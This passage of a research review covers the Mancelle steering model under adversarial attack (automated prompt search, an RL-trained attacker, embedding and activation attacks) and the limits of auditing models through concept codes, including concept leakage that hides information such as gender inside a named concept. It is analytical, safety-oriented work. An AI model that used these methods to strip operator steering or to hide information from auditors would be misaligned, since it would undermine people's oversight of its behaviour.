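| Prompt, after fine-tuning on steered answers | 1.61 / 1.08 | – | – |
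| List of units in the prompt, after the same fine-tuning | 1.13 / 1.06 | – | – |

Mancelle's lead over prompting Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 is within the margin of error, and those models write much better than Mancelle does. They were also trained on more than 20 times as much text. Mancelle clearly beats the steering vectors, which either barely work or ruin the text.

The most informative comparison is with a version of Pythia fine-tuned to follow a concept in its prompt. It learned from the same steered answers as Mancelle, but with a written instruction instead of a signal, and it steered more strongly and more fluently. Castillo and colleagues point out that the comparison favours this version because its instructions had the same form in training and testing. Even so, strong steering evidently does not require a separate channel when nobody is trying to counteract it.

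The printed samples also show problems that these scores miss. When someone asked why Kobe beef was so expensive and the target was loans and mortgages, the one-sentence method produced an answer about debt burdens and foreclosure, which also said that Kobe beef typically comes from Argentina. It actually comes from Japan. The model named Brazil and Argentina even at low strength, so steering isn't the only cause of the error.

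The judge's ratings are rough too. Three people rated a sample of 150 answers, and their concept scores matched the judge's 60% of the time and one another's only 54% of the time.

### Steering under attack

Castillo and colleagues then tested whether adversarial input could remove the concept and still leave a usable answer. They used three main kinds of attack. The first searched automatically for text to add to the user's request. The second used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write such text for each concept. The third, and strongest, gave the attacker full access to the model and allowed inputs that don't correspond to any real words.

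The table covers 50 concepts. For the automated search and the strongest test, it shows concept scores before and after the attack and, in brackets, the share of the score that remained. For the trained attacker, it shows how many of the clearly present concepts were largely removed without much loss of fluency.

| Method | Automated search | Trained attacker | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, from examples | 1.33 → 1.23 (92%) | 2 of 37 | 1.30 → 1.06 (81%) |
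| Mancelle, from a sentence | 1.16 → 1.02 (88%) | 1 of 33 | 1.21 → 0.97 (81%) |
| Qwen2.5, prompt | 1.24 → 0.32 (26%) | 37 of 39 | 1.25 → 0.56 (45%) |
| SmolLM3, prompt | 1.22 → 0.24 (19%) | 36 of 38 | 1.22 → 0.41 (34%) |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 0.95 → 0.51 (54%) | 24 of 29 | 0.95 → 0.39 (41%) |
| Pythia, fine-tuned prompt | 1.66 → 1.41 (85%) | 21 of 47 | 1.66 → 0.56 (33%) |
| Pythia, fine-tuned list of units | 1.26 → 0.92 (73%) | 11 of 33 | 1.23 → 0.44 (36%) |

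The contrast with ordinary prompting is larger than the percentages suggest. An unsteered answer from Qwen2.5 or SmolLM3 scores about 0.29, so the prompted models' scores of 0.32 and 0.24 mean that the automated search removed practically all of the steering. The prompted models also became more fluent under this attack, so the attacker got a usable answer.

After the automated search, the fine-tuned version of Pythia still expressed the concept more strongly than Mancelle did. Mancelle scored higher against the trained attacker, averaging 1.33 to fine-tuned Pythia's 1.14, and the gap was much wider in the strongest test. Training a model to follow its prompt can therefore protect the steering from weaker attacks, but the separate channel is more valuable against stronger ones.

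When Castillo and colleagues limited the strongest kind of input to mixtures of real tokens, Mancelle kept 91% or 92% of its concept score. Real text is even more restricted, so an attacker who can only write words would probably do worse than the 81% result suggests.

That result depends on what counts as input. Mancelle looks up 14 extra vectors for every token and adds them inside its layers, which the other models don't do. In the main test, the program calculated these vectors from the attacker's input. When the attacker could set them freely, the concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. Castillo and colleagues reasonably treat setting them freely as access to the model's internals, since no real token has such vectors.

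### A matched comparison

Mancelle-3B and the ordinary models differ in their training text, size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained Mancelle-400M and two ordinary decoders on the same text with the same recipe. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters, and one of the decoders is nearly as large, with 399 million. The other has 286 million and is the same as Mancelle-400M's decoder, but without the encoder and cross-attention.

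With examples, Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency score of 0.85. Prompting the 399-million-parameter decoder gave a concept score of 0.76, and LoRA gave 0.93, both with slightly better fluency. The difference in means had a concept score of 1.43 but a fluency score of 0.05. The smaller decoder gave similar results.

After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M, steered from examples, still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, while no method on either ordinary decoder scored above 0.93. The ordinary decoders kept about the same share of their scores as Mancelle because their steering was weak to begin with. The matched study is therefore stronger evidence that the design increases steering strength than that it improves robustness.

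The study also lacks the most useful control, an ordinary decoder fine-tuned to follow a concept in its prompt. That method gave the strongest ordinary steering at the larger size. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the advantage at 400 million parameters comes from the channel and how much from practice at following a signal.

### Costs and open weaknesses

Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5. Its combined score on six benchmarks, corrected for guessing, was 0.317, and Pythia's was 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the shortfall to training Mancelle on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times.

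Results from the smaller models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Mancelle-400M had a combined score of 0.154, while two ordinary decoders trained on the same documents for the same number of steps scored 0.221 and 0.213. Mancelle-400M's MMLU score of 20.8% was below the 25% expected from guessing. Repeated data can't easily explain the gap, since all three models trained on the same data. Splicing doesn't seem to be the cause either, since models trained with and without it had similar benchmark results.

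The text was repeated because labelling takes a lot of computing power. Running the text through Gemma and the SAE took 5% to 10% of the computing budget. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining.

The channel also gives little protection against someone who can alter the model's activations. Castillo and colleagues removed up to 39% of the concept by subtracting a direction for it, while keeping at least 80% of the original fluency. The same kind of attack removed at most 17% of the concept from prompted Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3. The channel resisted this attack no better than the ordinary methods did, and less well than a prompt.

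Another weakness is that Mancelle uses the text to predict signals for itself. A user who changes the text can therefore change the next signal, even though the text has no direct route into the encoder. Castillo and colleagues expect that deliberately manipulating the predictions would require full access to the model.

Their attacks provide little evidence about this risk because all the main tests ran Mancelle at its highest strength, where the target replaces the predictions entirely. At half strength, where the predictions still contribute, its concept score was only 0.37, barely above the score without steering. A user might therefore influence the channel whenever the operator leaves it partly or wholly to the model.

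Steering a model away from a concept can also go wrong. Reversing a signal fitted from examples worked on Mancelle, and damaged fluency less than the other methods did. But when Castillo and colleagues wrote a negative description instead, the one-sentence method steered *towards* the unwanted concept, so an operator who typed "avoid medical advice" might get more medical advice.

The channel carries only a small part of what operators want to control. Its 844 units describe what a passage is about and cannot express a rule such as "never forward the user's emails". The user's question still arrives as text, and so would an instruction hidden in an email. Castillo and colleagues tested whether text could remove a topic, but they did not test whether it could make an agent leak data or take a forbidden action. There is more direct evidence on those cases for instruction-hierarchy training,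 StruQ and ASIDE.

### Who holds the channel

Mancelle's resistance to attempts to change the subject doesn't depend on whether the person setting the channel has good intentions. Castillo and colleagues describe their method as a structure that doesn't commit a model to particular values. A hospital could use it to keep a model on medical topics when a patient's messages drift, and a lender could use it to bring up loans in conversations with people in debt.

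A high share of steering kept under attack is a problem for a user who asks the model to stop promoting something, because the request fails. An instruction hierarchy raises the same problem, since it ranks the operator above the user whatever the operator wants. Making the channel harder to override gives the operator even more power over the user, so limits on what operators may put in the channel have to come from outside the model.

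Anyone who obtains the model and runs it themselves also controls the channel. They can choose the signals directly, without having to defeat the protection against text. Castillo and colleagues have released Mancelle-3B's weights, so anyone who downloads them can set all 844 units.

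## What an auditor can learn from the codes

A lender that used the control channel of Mancelle, the model with a separate input for concepts, to bring up loans could leave a trace, because the program that sends the signals can also log them. An auditor could search the log for loans instead of reading thousands of conversations. This use of codes for oversight rests on four premises:

- the logged code is the one that the decoder used;
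- people can read it correctly;
- it contains the decision that the auditor cares about;
- nothing important gets around it.

Madsen and colleagues set a similar standard for Steerling, their model with named concepts. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training meets five conditions. The variables in an explanation must be part of the computation, the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes them, and training must have prepared the model for such changes. The variables must also have accurate names and together account for a large enough share of the prediction. None of these conditions covers the premise about the decision. An explanation can account for 90% of a prediction and still omit the part the auditor is asking about.

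### The code in the log

A code that an operator sets records an instruction, whether or not the model complied, whereas a code that a model infers from text is only evidence about that text and can be wrong. In the coin example, suppose someone sets the coin to 0 and the decoder writes 1, 1, 0. Given those bits, an encoder would assign a 90% probability to the coin being 1, so a log compiled afterwards would probably contain the wrong code. The program should therefore write the log during generation and note who set each value. This is essential with Mancelle, because its signal can blend the operator's target with the model's own predictions.

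Even a correct log doesn't show that the code affected the output, because a gate may have blocked it or the decoder may not have used it. An auditor can test for an effect by changing the code, keeping the earlier text and the random draws the same, and comparing the outputs. Steerling makes part of this test unnecessary, because the auditor can use simple arithmetic to calculate how changing one concept's strength affects a token's score when the rest of the score stays fixed.

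Tools that researchers add to an ordinary model offer no such guarantee. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the model never uses that property. They also cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts found different features. Two auditors could therefore log different features for the same answer.

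After Guide Labs announced Steerling, a forum commenter objected that training concept strengths to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, where they are part of the word's score, but the objection is stronger for the 32 layers below. Those layers could determine the word first, and the concept strengths could follow from that choice. Turning a concept down would still lower the word's score, but the concept would not explain why the model chose the word.

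Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests whether changing the concepts changes harmful answers. The company suppressed concepts that were active in such answers, or replaced them with the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that." The share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 80% to 29%. This is good evidence that the concept layer can change what the model writes, but weak evidence that the company found the cause of the harmful answers, because the pattern of a refusal might turn almost any answer into a refusal. A figure for harmless requests would help settle this, but the company gives none.

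### Reading a code

Discrete codes may be harder to interpret than they look. An auditor can collect every text with entry 412, but those texts may have no common theme. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, searched for themes in the 512-entry codebook of IRIS, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next in its environment, in this case the survival game Crafter.

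They recorded 714 rounds of play and estimated which parts of each picture most influenced which entry was chosen. They cut out those parts and compared them using an image-recognition network. If an entry stood for water, its cut-outs should resemble one another more than random pieces of the game do. For most entries, the difference was minimal. The cut-outs for entry 46 consistently showed the numbers in the player's inventory, and those for a few other entries matched things like grass or water, but some entries had several unrelated themes.

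This is indirect evidence about language models, and the method has weaknesses. The estimates of influence were blank 90% of the time, and Eaton and colleagues dropped those cases. The image network was also trained on a general image collection, not on Crafter. But their explanation also applies to text. IRIS is trained only to rebuild a whole picture from a combination of entries, so nothing in its training makes each entry stand for one thing. The same is true of T5VQVAE, the text autoencoder that spread the verb "is" over 24 entries.

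Steerling's named concepts had labels before training, so the question is whether the labels fit. Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human participants. For each of 100 concepts, a program listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that concept. It ranked each word $w$ by its lift for concept $c$:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)} .$$

If "checkmate" is one word in 1,000 in passages about chess and one in a million overall, its lift is 1,000. Nine people saw only the lists, wrote a name for each, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a concept. Of the lists they rated, 55% scored 4 or 5, and 17% scored 1 or 2, which meant the words looked like noise.

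Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name.

| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Steerling's label, written by a language model | 3.98 |
| Name written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Label of a different concept with similar wording | 2.72 |
| Label of a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

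Steerling's labels did better than the human names, perhaps because the language model had 50 to 100 tags for each concept, while the participants had only the word lists. The study is good evidence that the labels suit the training text, at least for a small sample, but it doesn't show what Steerling's concept strengths mean, because the word lists came from labelled passages rather than Steerling's activations.

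Two other measurements do involve the model. In the first, a judge model rated how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its label, and the average reached 3.81 out of 5 after instruction tuning. The judge came from the same model family that wrote the labels, Mistral Small 3.1, so its ratings may be too high. The second measured how well known concepts are detected in unseen passages, for which Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2%.

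Even with that AUC, an auditor could get mostly false alarms, because a typical concept is rare. With about eight labels per passage and 33,732 possible labels, an average concept occurs in about 24 of every 100,000 passages. Suppose the scores of passages with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 96.2%, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the passages without the concept would catch 57% of those with it. In 100,000 passages, the auditor would get about 14 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. Some of those 1,000 might be correct, since the labels don't cover everything in a passage, and the ratio would be much better for common concepts. For a rare concept, though, the auditor would need to read each flagged passage to confirm that the concept is there.

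Steerling also has 101,196 concepts that started without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that people can make sense of thousands of them. One responds to British spelling, one to the word "you" in six languages, and one to broken characters. Someone has to work out what each concept represents before an auditor can use it.

### The same codes and the wrong dose

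Suppose a medical chatbot tells one patient to take 5 mg of a drug once a day and tells another patient, in the same condition, to take 50 mg, which is ten times too much. For both answers, the log accurately records strengths of 0.9 for "dosage", 0.8 for "medical advice" and 0.7 for "formal tone".

Any rule that the auditor applies to the log is a function $g$ of the codes $c$. For answers $A$ and $B$,

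$$c(A) = c(B) \;\Rightarrow\; g(c(A)) = g(c(B)),$$

so the rule has to flag both answers or neither. Flagging everything about dosage may still be worthwhile if a pharmacist can check the results. But if one dose in 100 is wrong, the pharmacist will check 99 correct answers for every wrong one, and the codes give no help in deciding which to check first.

It might seem that a breakdown of the scores, like the one Steerling provides, would reveal the error. Suppose the named concepts contribute equally to "5" and "50" in both conversations, and the rest of the score comes from parts of the model without names:

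| Source of score | First patient, "5" | First patient, "50" | Second patient, "5" | Second patient, "50" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "50" is 27% for the first patient and 73% for the second. The named concepts supply more than half of every total but don't affect the choice between the doses. Because the dose is sampled, the first patient had a 27% risk of getting the wrong one, and two runs with the same activations up to that point could give different doses.

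One way to catch a wrong dose is to add a concept for "dose too high" to the code. Training it would require examples labelled by someone who knows the drug and the patient, and it would work only if the network could recognise the error. Another option is a more detailed code, such as a question-and-answer plan. The plan might include "What is the daily dose?" with the answer "50 mg", which a program could compare with an official reference. But the program could check the dose in the finished answer the same way.

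Codes save an auditor time by summarising the text, but they leave out detail. The half-bit codes in Fleuret's model, for example, could account for at most 19% of the uncertainty about each token. Codes are much better suited to questions about topic or tone, such as whether a lender's chatbot keeps bringing up loans, than to questions about a single number.

### Information hidden in a concept

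A decision can depend on information that bypasses the named concepts through the earlier text, the discovered concepts or the residual pathway. A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't indicate, as when "sports" carries information about gender. This second problem is called concept leakage, and Madsen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on it by Mahinpei and colleagues.

Some invented numbers show how this could work in a model like Steerling. At full strength, "sports" raises the score of "he" by 2 relative to "she", and the rest of the model favours "she" by 1.4. The network gives "sports" a strength of 0.9 for a report on a men's match and 0.5 for a report on a women's match, although both reports are entirely about sport. The advantage of "he" over "she" is then

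$$0.9 \times 2 - 1.4 = 0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times 2 - 1.4 = -0.4 .$$

If the model has to choose between the two pronouns, it writes "he" with 60% probability in the first report and 40% in the second. The auditor finds "sports" active in both and no concept for gender in either. The explanation is numerically correct, since lowering 0.9 to 0.5 has exactly the predicted effect, but the name "sports" is wrong.

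Concept strengths that can take any value between 0 and 1 can leak a lot of information. Steerling uses up to 32 named concepts at each position. If each strength hid one bit, they would hold 32 bits, and 17 are enough to specify any of the 100,281 tokens in its vocabulary. This is only an upper limit, because Steerling's output layer just adds up the concepts' contributions and so couldn't decode an arbitrary message hidden in them.

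The original concept bottleneck prevented this leakage by training the concept detector separately and giving the next component the true labels. Steerling's training supplied the true labels only part of the time, and never during instruction tuning. At that stage, the model can improve its predictions by encoding gender in the strength of the "sports" concept, and the loss that ties concept strengths to labels is the main pressure against this.

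None of Steerling's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly. The independence loss, for example, measures overlap between the named and the discovered concepts, so it could miss gender information that only "sports" carries. An auditor could collect passages that people judge to be equally about sport and try to predict gender from the strength of "sports" alone. Predictions better than chance would indicate leakage. Another test is to round each strength to 0 or 1. In the example, "sports" would be 1 in both reports (rounding 0.5 up), and the difference between the pronouns' probabilities would disappear. If rounding made a model's predictions much worse, the exact strengths must have carried information beyond whether each concept was present, though this could be legitimate information about how strongly each concept applied.

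Guide Labs' figure of over 84% for the concept module's contribution doesn't address leakage, because smuggled information counts towards the module's share.

### Tracing an answer to the prompt and the training text

Besides concepts, Steerling's tools link each output to words in the prompt and to passages in the training data. The score for a prompt word $i$ comes from a method called integrated gradients:

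$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}}) \cdot \nabla \ell_y\big(T^{(s)}\big).$$

Here $T_i$ is the word's embedding, $T_{\text{mask}}$ is the embedding that stands for a hidden word, and $\ell_y$ is the score of the output token. The program moves from the mask to the word in $S$ small steps, $T^{(s)}$, and adds up the changes in the score that the gradients predict. The mask is a sensible starting point because Steerling is trained to fill in hidden words. Ordinary GPT-style decoders have no mask embedding.

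Training uses either the mask or a real word, never a mixture, although Madsen and colleagues describe the steps in between as states that the model was trained on. An auditor can avoid the mixtures by hiding a word and measuring how the score changes. The paper defines the influence of a prompt word this way before it turns to integrated gradients.

The link to training data works differently:

1. The network that labelled the training text also turned each of about 11 billion passages into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
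2. Steerling processes a passage of its own output, and a program averages the activations into one vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. A small network converts that vector to 1,024 numbers.
4. A search returns the training passages with the most similar vectors.

Madsen and colleagues state that this finds similar text and doesn't measure influence. To measure influence, they would have to estimate how the output would change if a passage had not been in the training data, which takes too much computation at this scale. Guide Labs is less careful in its March post, where it refers to "specific training documents that shaped" an output.

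The post's examples show why the difference matters. For the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president", the results include a page about Abraham Lincoln, the 16th. For a proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, they include a passage about disproving statements by counterexample. Both passages are on related subjects, but the printed extracts don't include the fact that Obama was the 44th president or the proof about the square root of 2.

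Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages taken from the index, and it returned the right passage among the first ten results 96.8% of the time. This is a good check on the compression, which shrinks each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. It doesn't test the small network in step 3, which learns to reproduce the vector that the labelling network would compute from the same text. If that network did this perfectly, the search results would depend only on the words of the output, so the same words from any other model would return the same passages.

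The search can still be useful. A nearly identical passage gives an auditor a good lead on possible copying, and a search on harmful instructions may turn up similar material that the developer would want to remove. To find out whether the material led to the output, the developer would have to train a model without it, or at least estimate the effect of doing so.

### Questioning an ordinary model

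An auditor may not need a model with built-in codes. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a second language model to answer questions about the activations of an ordinary one. The second model starts as a copy of the first. It receives activations from a middle layer as if they were words, followed by a question such as "How will the assistant speak?"

To create training examples, the researchers put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question such as "What color is the sky?" The correct answer to a question about the activations is then "Like a pirate". They sometimes withheld the activations of the instruction, so that the second model had to infer the persona from the activations of the ordinary question. The set has 16,732 examples, covering personas, goals and facts stated in the prompt.

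In one test, a hidden prompt told Llama 3 8B to act as one of 25 scientists. A second model answered questions about Llama's activations on the user's messages, and GPT-4 used those answers to choose the most likely scientist. GPT-4 identified 92% of the scientists this way, about 19 percentage points more than it did from the written conversation alone. When Llama played Claude Shannon and hinted that it was a codebreaker, the text fitted Alan Turing equally well, but the activations pointed to Shannon.

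These answers can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the second model may make things up, since nobody has a true description of the activations to compare its answers with. They reply that it does well on tests with known answers, and that using it to steer the first model changes behaviour in the intended direction. These results support the method in general but don't verify any particular answer.

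The second model can also draw on what it learned in training. It named a country's currency from activations 87% of the time, compared with 18% for a linear probe. But if the activations only identify the country as Italy, the second model, a copy of Llama, can still produce "euro" from its training. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the first model was representing the currency.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make such answers easier to check by putting a list of concepts between the two models. An encoder turns each activation vector $a$ into

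$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big),$$

where TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts and sets the rest to zero. The answering model receives only $a'$ and the question. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the list to a particular answer.

The encoder and the answering model are first trained together on web text cut into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B processes the first two pieces, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the answering model predicts the third. The encoder is then held fixed while the answering model is trained on questions about Llama's assumptions about its users. On gender and age, which this training left out, the answering model eventually did about as well as LatentQA, which has access to the full activations. It did poorly when it was given the features of an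 ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of the jointly trained encoder's output. Joint training may have produced more useful concepts, or it may have let the encoder and the answering model develop conventions that people can't read.

An auditor can trace an answer to the concepts behind it, but those concepts also need interpretation. In one conversation, Llama had information suggesting that the user was male. The automatically written descriptions of the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis" and didn't mention gender.

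Llama's refusals of harmful requests typically mention the user's safety, whereas the answering model's explanations mention legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that concepts associated with liability were active, and suggest that liability influences the refusals. But a dangerous request might activate these concepts simply because its subject carries legal risks. To find out whether they affect refusals, researchers would have to suppress them in Llama itself and count the refusals again. Changing the encoder's list would alter only the explanation, whereas changing a concept in Steerling alters the model's own output.

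| Audit question | Log of codes that people set | Steerling's concepts | Similar training text | Questions about activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the operator ask for? | Yes, for anything sent as a code | No | No | Sometimes, as with hidden personas |
| Which topics raised this word's score? | No | Yes, at the last step | No | No |
| What does the model assume about the user? | No | Only if a concept covers it | No | Yes, with errors |
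| Did the model copy this passage? | No | No | It can supply a lead | No |
| Is the dose correct? | No | No | No | No |

Questions about activations might at least help explain what went wrong with the 50 mg answer. If the activations indicated that the model represented 5 mg as the correct dose, the error would have arisen somewhere between that knowledge and the text. Similarly, the probes in the triage study seemed to detect emergencies that the model's answers missed. If the model had learned the wrong dose, its activations would probably contain the same mistake, and an auditor would need a source outside the model to discover it.
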